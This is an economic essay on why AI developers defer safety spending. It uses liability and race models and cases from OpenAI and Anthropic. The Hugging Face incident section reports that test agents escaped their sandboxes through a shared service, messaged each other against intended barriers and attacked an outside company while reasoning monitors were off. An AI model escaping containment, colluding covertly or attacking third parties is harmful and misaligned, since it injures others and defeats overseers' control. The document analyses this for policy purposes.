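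The probability p is the amount by which the safeguard would reduce the risk, which can be much less than the whole risk. If the yearly risk is 4% and the safeguard would prevent half of all accidents, p is 2%. A developer that doubts the safeguard works will use a lower p and wait longer.

Running costs make delay more attractive. A developer that postpones monitoring for a year earns a return on the purchase price, as it would by postponing a building, and also never has to pay that year's monitoring bills. If the $200 million safeguard also cost $50 million a year to run, the developer would gain $110 million by waiting, and the break-even share would rise from 30% to 55%.

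The gain from waiting also depends on how the safeguard's price changes. If it gets 10% cheaper over the year, waiting saves another $20 million and the break-even share rises to 40%. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell by far more than 10%. If adding the safeguard later costs 20% more, as it might with isolated test environments, the gain from waiting shrinks to $20 million and the break-even share falls to 10%. A self-interested developer would therefore be more likely to postpone a software filter than the layout of a data centre.

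The developer faces the same choice the next year. If nothing has changed, it waits again, and an extra 2% risk each year becomes a 9.6% chance of an accident over five years, which it might never have accepted in a single decision. As models become more capable, the potential harm can grow until the safeguard is worth building. Suppose the developer bears 10% of the harm, and the harm grows by half each year. Its expected loss rises from $20 million to $30 million, $45 million and then $67.5 million, so it builds in the fourth year. If the safeguard takes two years to build, the developer should have started in the second year.

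### How much of the harm the developer bears

The share s is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on the law, how customers react and whether anyone can trace the harm to its source. Tracing can be hard because a thief who uses stolen model weights has no reason to reveal where they came from.

Even a developer that is legally responsible for all the harm it causes may not pay for all of it. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A court can't collect more than a company owns, so a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for ignores the excess when making decisions. Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, does too much risky activity and has less reason to buy liability insurance.

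In the example, a developer gains $60 million by waiting but adds a 2% risk. It will therefore wait if it has less than $3 billion to lose, because 2% of $3 billion is $60 million. A start-up worth $1 billion would expect to lose at most $20 million, even if a court held it liable for the full $10 billion.

Limited liability explains less about the largest developers. A company with $500 billion to lose would expect to lose up to $10 billion from a 2% risk of ruin, so it would build a $200 million safeguard at once. Limited liability affects such a company's decision only when a catastrophe is both enormous and very unlikely. For example, if an accident would do $5 trillion of harm and waiting raises its probability by one in 10,000, waiting adds $500 million to society's expected loss but at most $50 million to the company's. The company still gains $60 million by waiting.

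The type of liability also affects a company's incentive to be careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because enough care removes their liability completely.

Suppose the yearly risk is 4% without the safeguard and 2% with it, and a court would regard the safeguard as the minimum level of care. A developer that waits is then liable for the whole 4%. It will wait only if it has less than $1.5 billion to lose, compared with $3 billion under strict liability. This works only if courts can tell which safeguards a careful developer would have had, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months and companies keep much of their security secret.

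### When waiting is reasonable

A developer that waits may learn something as well as earn a return on its money. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) deals with investments that a company can't undo but can delay. A company that makes such an investment gives up the option to find out more first. Dixit and Pindyck conclude that it should invest only if the expected benefit covers the value of this option as well as the cost of the investment.

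Suppose the developer will know in a year whether it needs the safeguard, and there is a probability q that it will. If it builds now and turns out not to need the safeguard, it has wasted the whole price. Its gain from waiting becomes

r × K + (1 − q) × K

With the same $200 million safeguard and a q of 50%, a developer that waits gains $60 million in returns and avoids $100 million in waste. If the average accident risk is still 2%, the break-even share rises from 30% to 80%. If the developer is 90% sure that it will need the safeguard, the avoided waste is only $20 million and the break-even share is 40%. If it could reuse the equipment for something else, it would waste less and have less reason to wait.

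Society also benefits from avoiding waste. When q is 50%, the overall loss from waiting falls from $140 million to $40 million. If the risk were slightly smaller, waiting would be the right decision for everybody.

The argument for waiting works only if the developer learns whether it needs the safeguard before an accident happens, because learning it from the accident would be too late to prevent the harm. A developer that claims to be waiting for information should be able to name the test or research result that would make it build the safeguard, and say when it expects that result. If it can't name one, it is only postponing the expense.

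Irreversible harm weakens the case for waiting, because an accident can remove options just as an investment can. A developer that buys an unnecessary security system loses the money but can stop using the system, whereas it can't recall stolen weights. Waiting is even harder to justify if the safeguard takes years to build.

A developer can often avoid this problem by postponing the risky activity along with the safeguard. If it has no secure place to run a dangerous test, it can leave the test until it has one. Waiting then adds almost no risk, and the developer mainly loses research time. OpenAI has made a similar promise to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", but the promise is weakened by the fact that OpenAI decides when it applies.

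### How budgets favour delay

Developers don't necessarily calculate any of this. Managers divide chips, staff and money among teams that all want more, and ordinary ways of dividing them can also delay safety spending.

Compute is probably the hardest resource for a safety team to get if managers allot it by expected improvements to models. Suppose two teams each ask for 1,000 chips for a month. A capability team has run a small trial and predicts that its method will make the next model better at programming. A safety team predicts that its project will make a certain kind of accident less likely. Managers can check the capability team's prediction within weeks but may never find out whether the safety team was right. They may therefore choose the capability project even if the safety project is worth more. If the company reopens its budget every quarter, the safety team has to make its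 case again each time.

The benefits of a safeguard are hard to see even in hindsight. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 4% to 2%. Over ten years, a company has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident with the safeguard and a 66% chance without it. Most companies that skipped the safeguard would have had no accident, and their managers could reasonably feel that they had saved money.

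Safety frameworks can add to the delay by tying safeguards to capability thresholds, because a safeguard looks optional until a model reaches the threshold. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, so it has a financial reason to treat an unclear result as showing that the model is still below the threshold. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who want to get on with their work tend to ask for more evidence before accepting a conclusion that would require more spending.

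A developer with the money for a safeguard also may not be able to hire the people to build it right away. Engineers who understand both large AI systems and defence against skilled hackers are scarce, and many of them could also improve the systems that train new models. Moving 20 such engineers to security for six months costs ten engineer-years of salary, but a manager may care more about the delay to the next model.

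Any of these causes could make a developer defer safety spending, even without a large externality. Two cases at OpenAI provide some evidence about which causes matter in practice.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

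The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, for example, that was 100 units a year, OpenAI set aside 20 units every year, and its total compute tripled annually, the share would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. Over all four years, the pledge would take 80 of 4,000 units, or 2%. If OpenAI instead meant 20 units spread over the four years, or 5 a year, the share would be 0.5%.

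The wording of OpenAI's pledge leaves the timing unclear. One source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, managers could turn down a request in any quarter and still believe that the company would keep its promise later. Deferral would also save money. If computing power became 30% cheaper each year, a given amount would cost about a third as much in the fourth year as in the first.

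OpenAI pledged the compute to a research problem and expected many teams to contribute. The Superalignment team was its "chief basic research bet", but compute that other teams spent on the same problem could also have counted toward the pledge. The pledge did not cover work on the safety of existing products, because the announcement described the new effort as additional to that work.

Kahn's May 2024 Fortune article draws on six people familiar with the team, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed these decisions and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology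 officer, helped make them. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His public account makes the anonymous ones more credible. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites, folded its work into the company's wider research.

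OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a reply on X and wrote that the company needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also called for rigorous testing and "world-class security". The reply, as Kahn quotes it, gives no figure for the team's compute and does not explain why executives turned down its requests.

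According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in 2026 found that the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew doesn't specify how the New Yorker measured this. If the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power would be lower, because older chips are slower. For example, 2% of the chips at a third of the usual speed would provide about 0.7% of the computing power.

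Several people describe the same quarterly budgets and rejected requests, so the evidence that internal allocation held the team back is fairly strong. Leike blamed a focus on products, which fits the idea that OpenAI gave compute to whatever promised better models soonest, but neither he nor Kahn's sources describe how executives ranked the requests.

A disagreement about research could also explain the decisions. Kahn interprets Altman and Brockman's reply as favouring tests of models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. That position is defensible on grounds of option value, since research on systems that don't exist yet may turn out to be useless. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected the team's priorities to "evolve substantially". But OpenAI knew about this uncertainty when it made the pledge and could have promised less.

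Internal politics seems to have mattered as well. Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough influence to win compute for the team. In November 2023 he voted to remove Altman as chief executive, and he did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said that the team's compute problems then got worse, and another said that they had existed from the start. Either way, the pledge depended on a powerful supporter in a way that a formal budget floor would not.

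OpenAI's pledge covered four years but set no yearly targets, so the company had nothing it could clearly miss in the first year. A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for the shortfall, because the team had researchers with ambitious ideas but lacked the chips to try them. The lack of chips slowed their work without stopping it, and in December 2023 the team published a study in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. Capability thresholds don't explain the shortfall either, because the pledge applied from the start, whatever OpenAI's models could do.

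### Missing protections in the Hugging Face incident

Superalignment was a research programme, but OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about infrastructure. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents got out of their isolated environments, reached the internet and then attacked Hugging Face's systems between the 11th and 13th.

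OpenAI described the failures in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. OpenAI had built most of the kinds of protection the tests needed, but several did not cover these tests or had gaps.

| Protection | State before the breach |
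|---|---|
| Barrier between agents and the internet | In place and tested, but agents could get around it through a shared software service |
| Barriers between agents | Intended, but the same service let agents exchange messages |
| Filters, instructions and action reviews used for customers | Not applied to these tests |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not on these tests |
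| Network security alerts | Working, with an alert two weeks before the breach |
| Rules for passing on warnings and stopping tests | Weak, by OpenAI's own account |

It is unclear whether deferred spending caused the barriers to fail. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI might have found those flaws by spending more on testing, but a safeguard can fail even when a developer pays for it on time.

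The shared service looks more like a compromise. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that its makers had not explicitly designed it to keep users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated through it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the controls "balanced security and utility", given how it understood the threat at the time. Some tests needed software packages or web pages and would have been harder to run in a completely sealed environment. The evidence shows that OpenAI traded some security for researchers' convenience, but not that it rejected a stronger design because of its price.

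OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of the protections it uses for customers. The tests were meant to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement. In later experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Using them in July might have prevented the incident, but it might also have hidden some of the abilities OpenAI wanted to find.

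That reason does not apply to monitoring, because software that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent less capable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, since the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and the company's plans for fixing the problems were outside their scope.

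OpenAI said the monitors weren't running because it had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, which it described as internal use of its frontier models and their main training runs. Its documents differ on how much research this covered. The technical report describes a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads", while the public summary also mentions monitoring many frontier training runs. According to both, OpenAI had not extended the monitoring to these tests.

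A rough calculation suggests that cost does not explain this gap. OpenAI later put the overhead of monitoring at about 20% of the compute being monitored, so if the tests used $10 million of compute, monitoring them would have cost $2 million. Fortune's experts put the compute for the investigation at $4 million or more. If OpenAI also lost a tenth of its research for two weeks because of the incident, that would add $74 million at its 2025 rate of spending. Monitoring would then have been worth buying if it cut the chance of such an incident by at least 2.6 percentage points, without counting any harm to Hugging Face.

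The figures for the compute used by the tests and the research lost are guesses, but they would have to be far off for leaving the tests unmonitored to look like a shrewd decision. The expensive part of a monitoring system is building it, and OpenAI had already done that. It seems more likely that the company underestimated p because it trusted the barriers around the tests. The fact that it would bear only a small share of the harm may still have contributed indirectly, since a developer has less reason to check its risk estimates when it expects other people to bear most of the damage.

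OpenAI also had several chances to correct the mistake. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the affected service, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

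These decisions fit the idea that prevented harm is invisible. The drawbacks of stopping a test are immediate and visible to everyone involved, while on 27 June the attack on Hugging Face was still only a possibility. But that explanation is an inference about what the staff were thinking, whereas the documented problem is that information did not reach the people who needed it. In its summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", slightly stronger wording than the "could have" in its technical report.

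OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data. It found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack and OpenAI had missed its own alert on 19 July, the tests might have been recorded as another few weeks without an accident.

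There is better evidence that OpenAI tied safeguards to its own judgements about its models. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so protections designed for customers did not cover it. OpenAI also ran the tests partly to decide which safeguards its models would need. A developer that adds protection only after such a test has none during the test, which is a problem when the test is dangerous.

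OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after deciding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Because the extra monitoring depended on that classification, a different reading of the same test results could have postponed the expense. This is not an example of a developer delaying a judgement to save money, since OpenAI's decision led to more monitoring.

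OpenAI does not blame a shortage of specialists in either of its accounts. After the incident, the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, so it already had at least some people with useful skills and had assigned them to other work.

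## How competition changes the decision

A developer with rivals can lose customers while it builds a safeguard. In the earlier example, a developer without rivals put off a $200 million safeguard whenever it would bear less than 30% of the harm from an accident. If building the safeguard also delayed a release and the developer lost $100 million of business to a rival, it would put the safeguard off whenever it would bear less than 80% of the harm.

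That calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each developer also responds to what it expects the others to do. Economists model this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

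score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

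Suppose two firms, A and B, both have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each firm's expected payoff is then its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
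| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 46% |

If both firms take every precaution, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. But A can raise its payoff to 0.54 by lowering its safety level to 0.8, which gives B a reason to cut its own precautions. The cuts stop when both firms' safety levels reach 0.5, because either firm would then lose a little by raising or lowering its safety alone. At that point, each firm's expected payoff has halved to 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

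With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with the same values of e and μ would choose a safety level of 0.2, for an 80% chance of disaster. If the two firms minded losing half as much, they would take every precaution. They would do the same if μ doubled, because skill would then matter more and cutting corners would win fewer races.

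In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that the disaster affects all of them equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Unlike the developer in the one-firm calculation, the winner can't leave the damage to others, but it still cuts its precautions.

The result depends on the race having a single finishing line and on safety work slowing a team down. Testing before a release fits the second condition fairly well, but guards at a data centre don't, unless the developer has to wait for them before training or releasing a model.

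### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
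| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. The leader can take every precaution if it is far ahead, but very few if a rival is close behind.

More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

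Developers may reduce risk by revealing their capabilities rather than keeping them secret. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the 2022 working paper version found that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where a team can almost guarantee a win by cutting corners.

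*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race, using a repeated two-player game in which players could progress faster by adding to their own risk. Players who fell behind took more risks, as Armstrong and colleagues predict for weak teams. However, participants in a game have much less at stake than a company's managers.

### When firms can hold back together

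In a race like this, both firms would prefer that both were careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when they could manage it. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat the choice as one between developing responsibly and failing to, with four possible payoffs for a firm:

- a if both firms are careful
- b if it is careful and its rival isn't
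- c if it cuts corners and its rival doesn't
- d if both cut corners

If the firm believes its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful itself when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose each firm gets 10 (a) if both are careful and 4 (d) if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 (c) and the careful firm gets 2 (b). Each firm then does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 4 instead of 10. If customers or courts punish careless firms enough to reduce c to 8, being careful becomes the better choice for a firm that is more than 50% confident its rival will be careful too. If b also rises to 3, the firm needs to be only about 33% confident.

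The inequality implies that firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from joint care, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating, or lose more when everyone cuts corners. Trust and incentives also affect each other, because a firm can reasonably trust its rival more when it sees that the rival has gained a reason to be careful. Repeated dealings help too, since firms can reward care and retaliate against carelessness. But trust can also break down if each firm's suspicion gives the other a reason to be suspicious.

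Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real firms can differ in how careful they are, and can underinvest in safety unintentionally. It may also be unclear whether a firm is keeping an agreement. This is a serious problem for safety infrastructure, because a developer that wanted to match its rivals' spending on something such as weight security couldn't find out what they spent.

Industries can sometimes regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues contrast the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which observers generally consider less successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

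### Compute prices and the safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that isn't. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term in 2019, and Jensen and colleagues built a model around it. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by everyone's performance added together. Its expected payoff is

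σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (compute for safety + compute for performance)

Here σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, d is the loss this developer would suffer from a disaster, and r is the price of compute. The prize for winning is 1.

The safety tax enters through the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster:

safety odds = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

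A and B measure how productive a developer is at safety and performance work, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. If θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, if safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, α and β are 0.5 and the threshold is 1. Suppose a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (safety odds of 4 to 1) doubles its compute for both safety and performance. That chance rises to 83% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 74% if θ is 2.

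A developer could therefore keep its safety share constant and still become less safe as its compute grew several-fold a year. Whether this is happening at frontier developers depends on θ, which nobody has measured for them.

Subsidizing compute for only one developer can improve or reduce safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes that developer so hard to beat that it can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning has a fixed value. If better performance were valuable in itself, the developer would have a reason to keep pursuing it. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety even if it goes to a somewhat more careful developer, because competitors may cut corners to keep up.

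Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computing equilibria for many combinations of values rather than proving them mathematically. They also assume that safety improves predictably with compute, but acknowledge that there is much less evidence for this than for performance improving predictably with compute.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the arrival of AGI becomes more dangerous.

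When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose that the prize is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. The winner expects to gain 60 from the prize and lose 80 from the catastrophe, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race still expects to lose 80. If it joins and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose 65. Joining is the better choice unless it raises the risk of catastrophe above about 47%.

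The critical number of competitors also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, firms may use enough of the extra resources for safety to reduce the danger, but beyond the critical number, extra resources increase it. Limiting every developer's compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few competitors.

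These results assume an enormous reward for being first and a catastrophe that hurts every firm, including those that have left the race. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the results help explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to develop it. An executive who would prefer a slower race may still see no benefit in leaving it if rivals stay in.

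One firm can sometimes improve the outcome alone by convincing the others that it will be careful. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, if B could credibly commit to full safety, A would do best with a safety level of about 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 14%, and both firms would have higher payoffs than in the race. However, Gan (2026) models three developers under different assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds that one developer's restraint achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction from a rule that binds all three.

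### What being first is worth

All of these models assume that the leader gains substantially from being ahead. For a frontier developer, that gain depends largely on how long it keeps the customers it wins.

Suppose Anthropic delayed a model by two weeks and a rival took 1% of its customers. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, losing those customers for a year would cost $680 million in sales, and losing them for a month would cost about $57 million. The yearlong loss is much larger than the roughly $130 million calculated earlier for the delay itself, while the one-month loss is smaller.

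An article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it, as with a telephone system. Without one, customers who left a developer during a delay could come back for its next good model.

Askell and colleagues list other advantages of arriving late, such as learning from the leader's research and knowing more about the market and the rules. They accept that their assumption of at least a moderate first-mover advantage may be wrong for AI, in which case developers would face less pressure to skip safety work. They also doubt that the race has a definite end. Without one, a developer that is behind can catch up later, but it can never safely relax.

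Developers may believe that a lead will last. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", his term for using AI to build better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, a short delay could turn into a long one. A developer that believes this will act as if being first is very valuable, even if its customers would be willing to wait two weeks.

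### OpenAI's testing time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a careful firm that delays a release for extra testing and so risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. OpenAI is the best-known case of a developer that appears to have responded to this pressure.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

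The reduction in testing time fits the prediction that leaders with close rivals take fewer precautions. OpenAI was further ahead of its competitors in early 2023 than two years later. But GPT-4 was a less familiar kind of system, and testers had fewer automated tools for examining it, so some reduction would have been reasonable even without competition.

Automation could explain a shorter schedule for running prepared questions, but it helps less when people have to work out which questions to ask. OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if it had shown that the shorter process found the same problems as the longer one.

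### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, also from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

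A reasonable argument supports such a clause. Suppose a filter that blocks help with weapons would prevent $200 million of expected harm. If a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter, and nine out of ten attackers can use that one instead, OpenAI's filter prevents only $20 million. Paying for it may no longer be worthwhile, even from society's point of view. But the argument applies only to misuse that attackers can move to another model. It doesn't cover the risk that OpenAI's own agents break into a company, because a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that risk.

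The clause could also weaken cooperation. If every developer had a similar clause, a single careless release could allow all the others to lower their standards. Requiring each to remain more protective than the careless developer would limit the drop, but standards could still end up well below where they started. The clause shows that OpenAI thinks competition might justify weaker safeguards, but it isn't evidence that competition has already led OpenAI to weaken any.

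Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original policy's unilateral pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

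The race models partly support this argument. In the two-firm example, if B switched from 0.5 to full safety and A didn't respond, the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, and B's payoff would halve. A pledge to switch would be much more valuable if A believed it and became more careful in response. Anthropic's decision makes sense if it expected its rivals to ignore a pause, but Anthropic also gave up whatever influence its pledge had on them.

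Anthropic seems to have kept this position. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 indicates that the company will accept evaluators inside it even if other developers don't, but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Of the three cases, the dropped pledge is the clearest evidence that competition changes safety policy, because Anthropic explicitly made its willingness to pause depend on its lead. But a company that wanted to avoid an expensive promise for other reasons would also have had good reason to give that explanation.

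### How competition could raise standards

Competition can also make a developer spend more on safety. A bank that uses an AI agent to process payments will pay more for one that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data. Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax may be small or even negative where only safe systems perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars. A developer that skipped safety work on such a product would fall behind commercially.

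Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. On this view, competition is dangerous mainly when firms can win by being careless, and governments or customers can change that without reducing the number of firms.

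Market pressure works best against failures that customers can see and that hurt them. A bank will notice if an AI agent sends money to the wrong account. It probably can't tell how well the developer protects its model weights, and it may lose nothing if a thief uses stolen weights to attack a hospital. Competition for business customers could therefore increase spending on reliable agents without giving developers a similar reason to spend on weight security.

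Customers may even penalise some safeguards. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model in discussing why the company struggled in the third quarter of 2026. If customers left because they didn't want Anthropic to keep their data, competition favoured more privacy and somewhat less monitoring.

Anthropic also argues that a developer can start a "race to the top" by adopting a good practice and putting pressure on others to match it. It published its scaling policy in September 2023, and METR later compared safety frameworks from 12 companies. This fits Anthropic's argument, but governments were also asking for such policies, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul many developers promised to publish them, so it is hard to know how many would have published one because of Anthropic alone.

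Safety methods can spread more easily than expensive commitments. Anthropic published how it used probes to make its classifiers cheaper, and OpenAI's monitoring system also uses probes. OpenAI may have developed its version independently, but once a method is public, rivals can save on research and pay only to build it, which makes being careful cheaper for everyone. Copying the design of a secure building saves a rival less, because it still has to pay for construction.

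The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence of how effective these are in the long term. Developers can also imitate each other in weakening their safety commitments. For example, a developer that sees Anthropic drop its pledge to pause may find it easier to drop one of its own.

### Separating competition from cost-cutting

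A developer might postpone a safeguard because of competition from a rival, to save money, or because it has found a cheaper way to do the same work. Internal records could help tell these explanations apart, since each leads to different predictions.

| Evidence | Competition | Ordinary cost-cutting | Greater efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time and budget | Time falls, even if the budget rises | Budget falls, even if time doesn't | Both can fall |
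| Safeguards that don't delay a release | Little change | Cuts here too | Little change |
| When the change happens | Close to rivals' launches | When the company is short of money | After new testing tools arrive |
| Results of repeating the longer tests | Missed problems | Missed problems | Few missed problems |

No single row is enough to identify the cause, because a company can be short of money after losing customers to a rival, and investors may press for quick releases whatever competitors do. The most useful evidence would probably be a record of the decision itself. If managers had planned four weeks of testing, then cut it to one after learning a rival's launch date, competition would be the obvious explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if they restored the four weeks when the rival postponed its launch.

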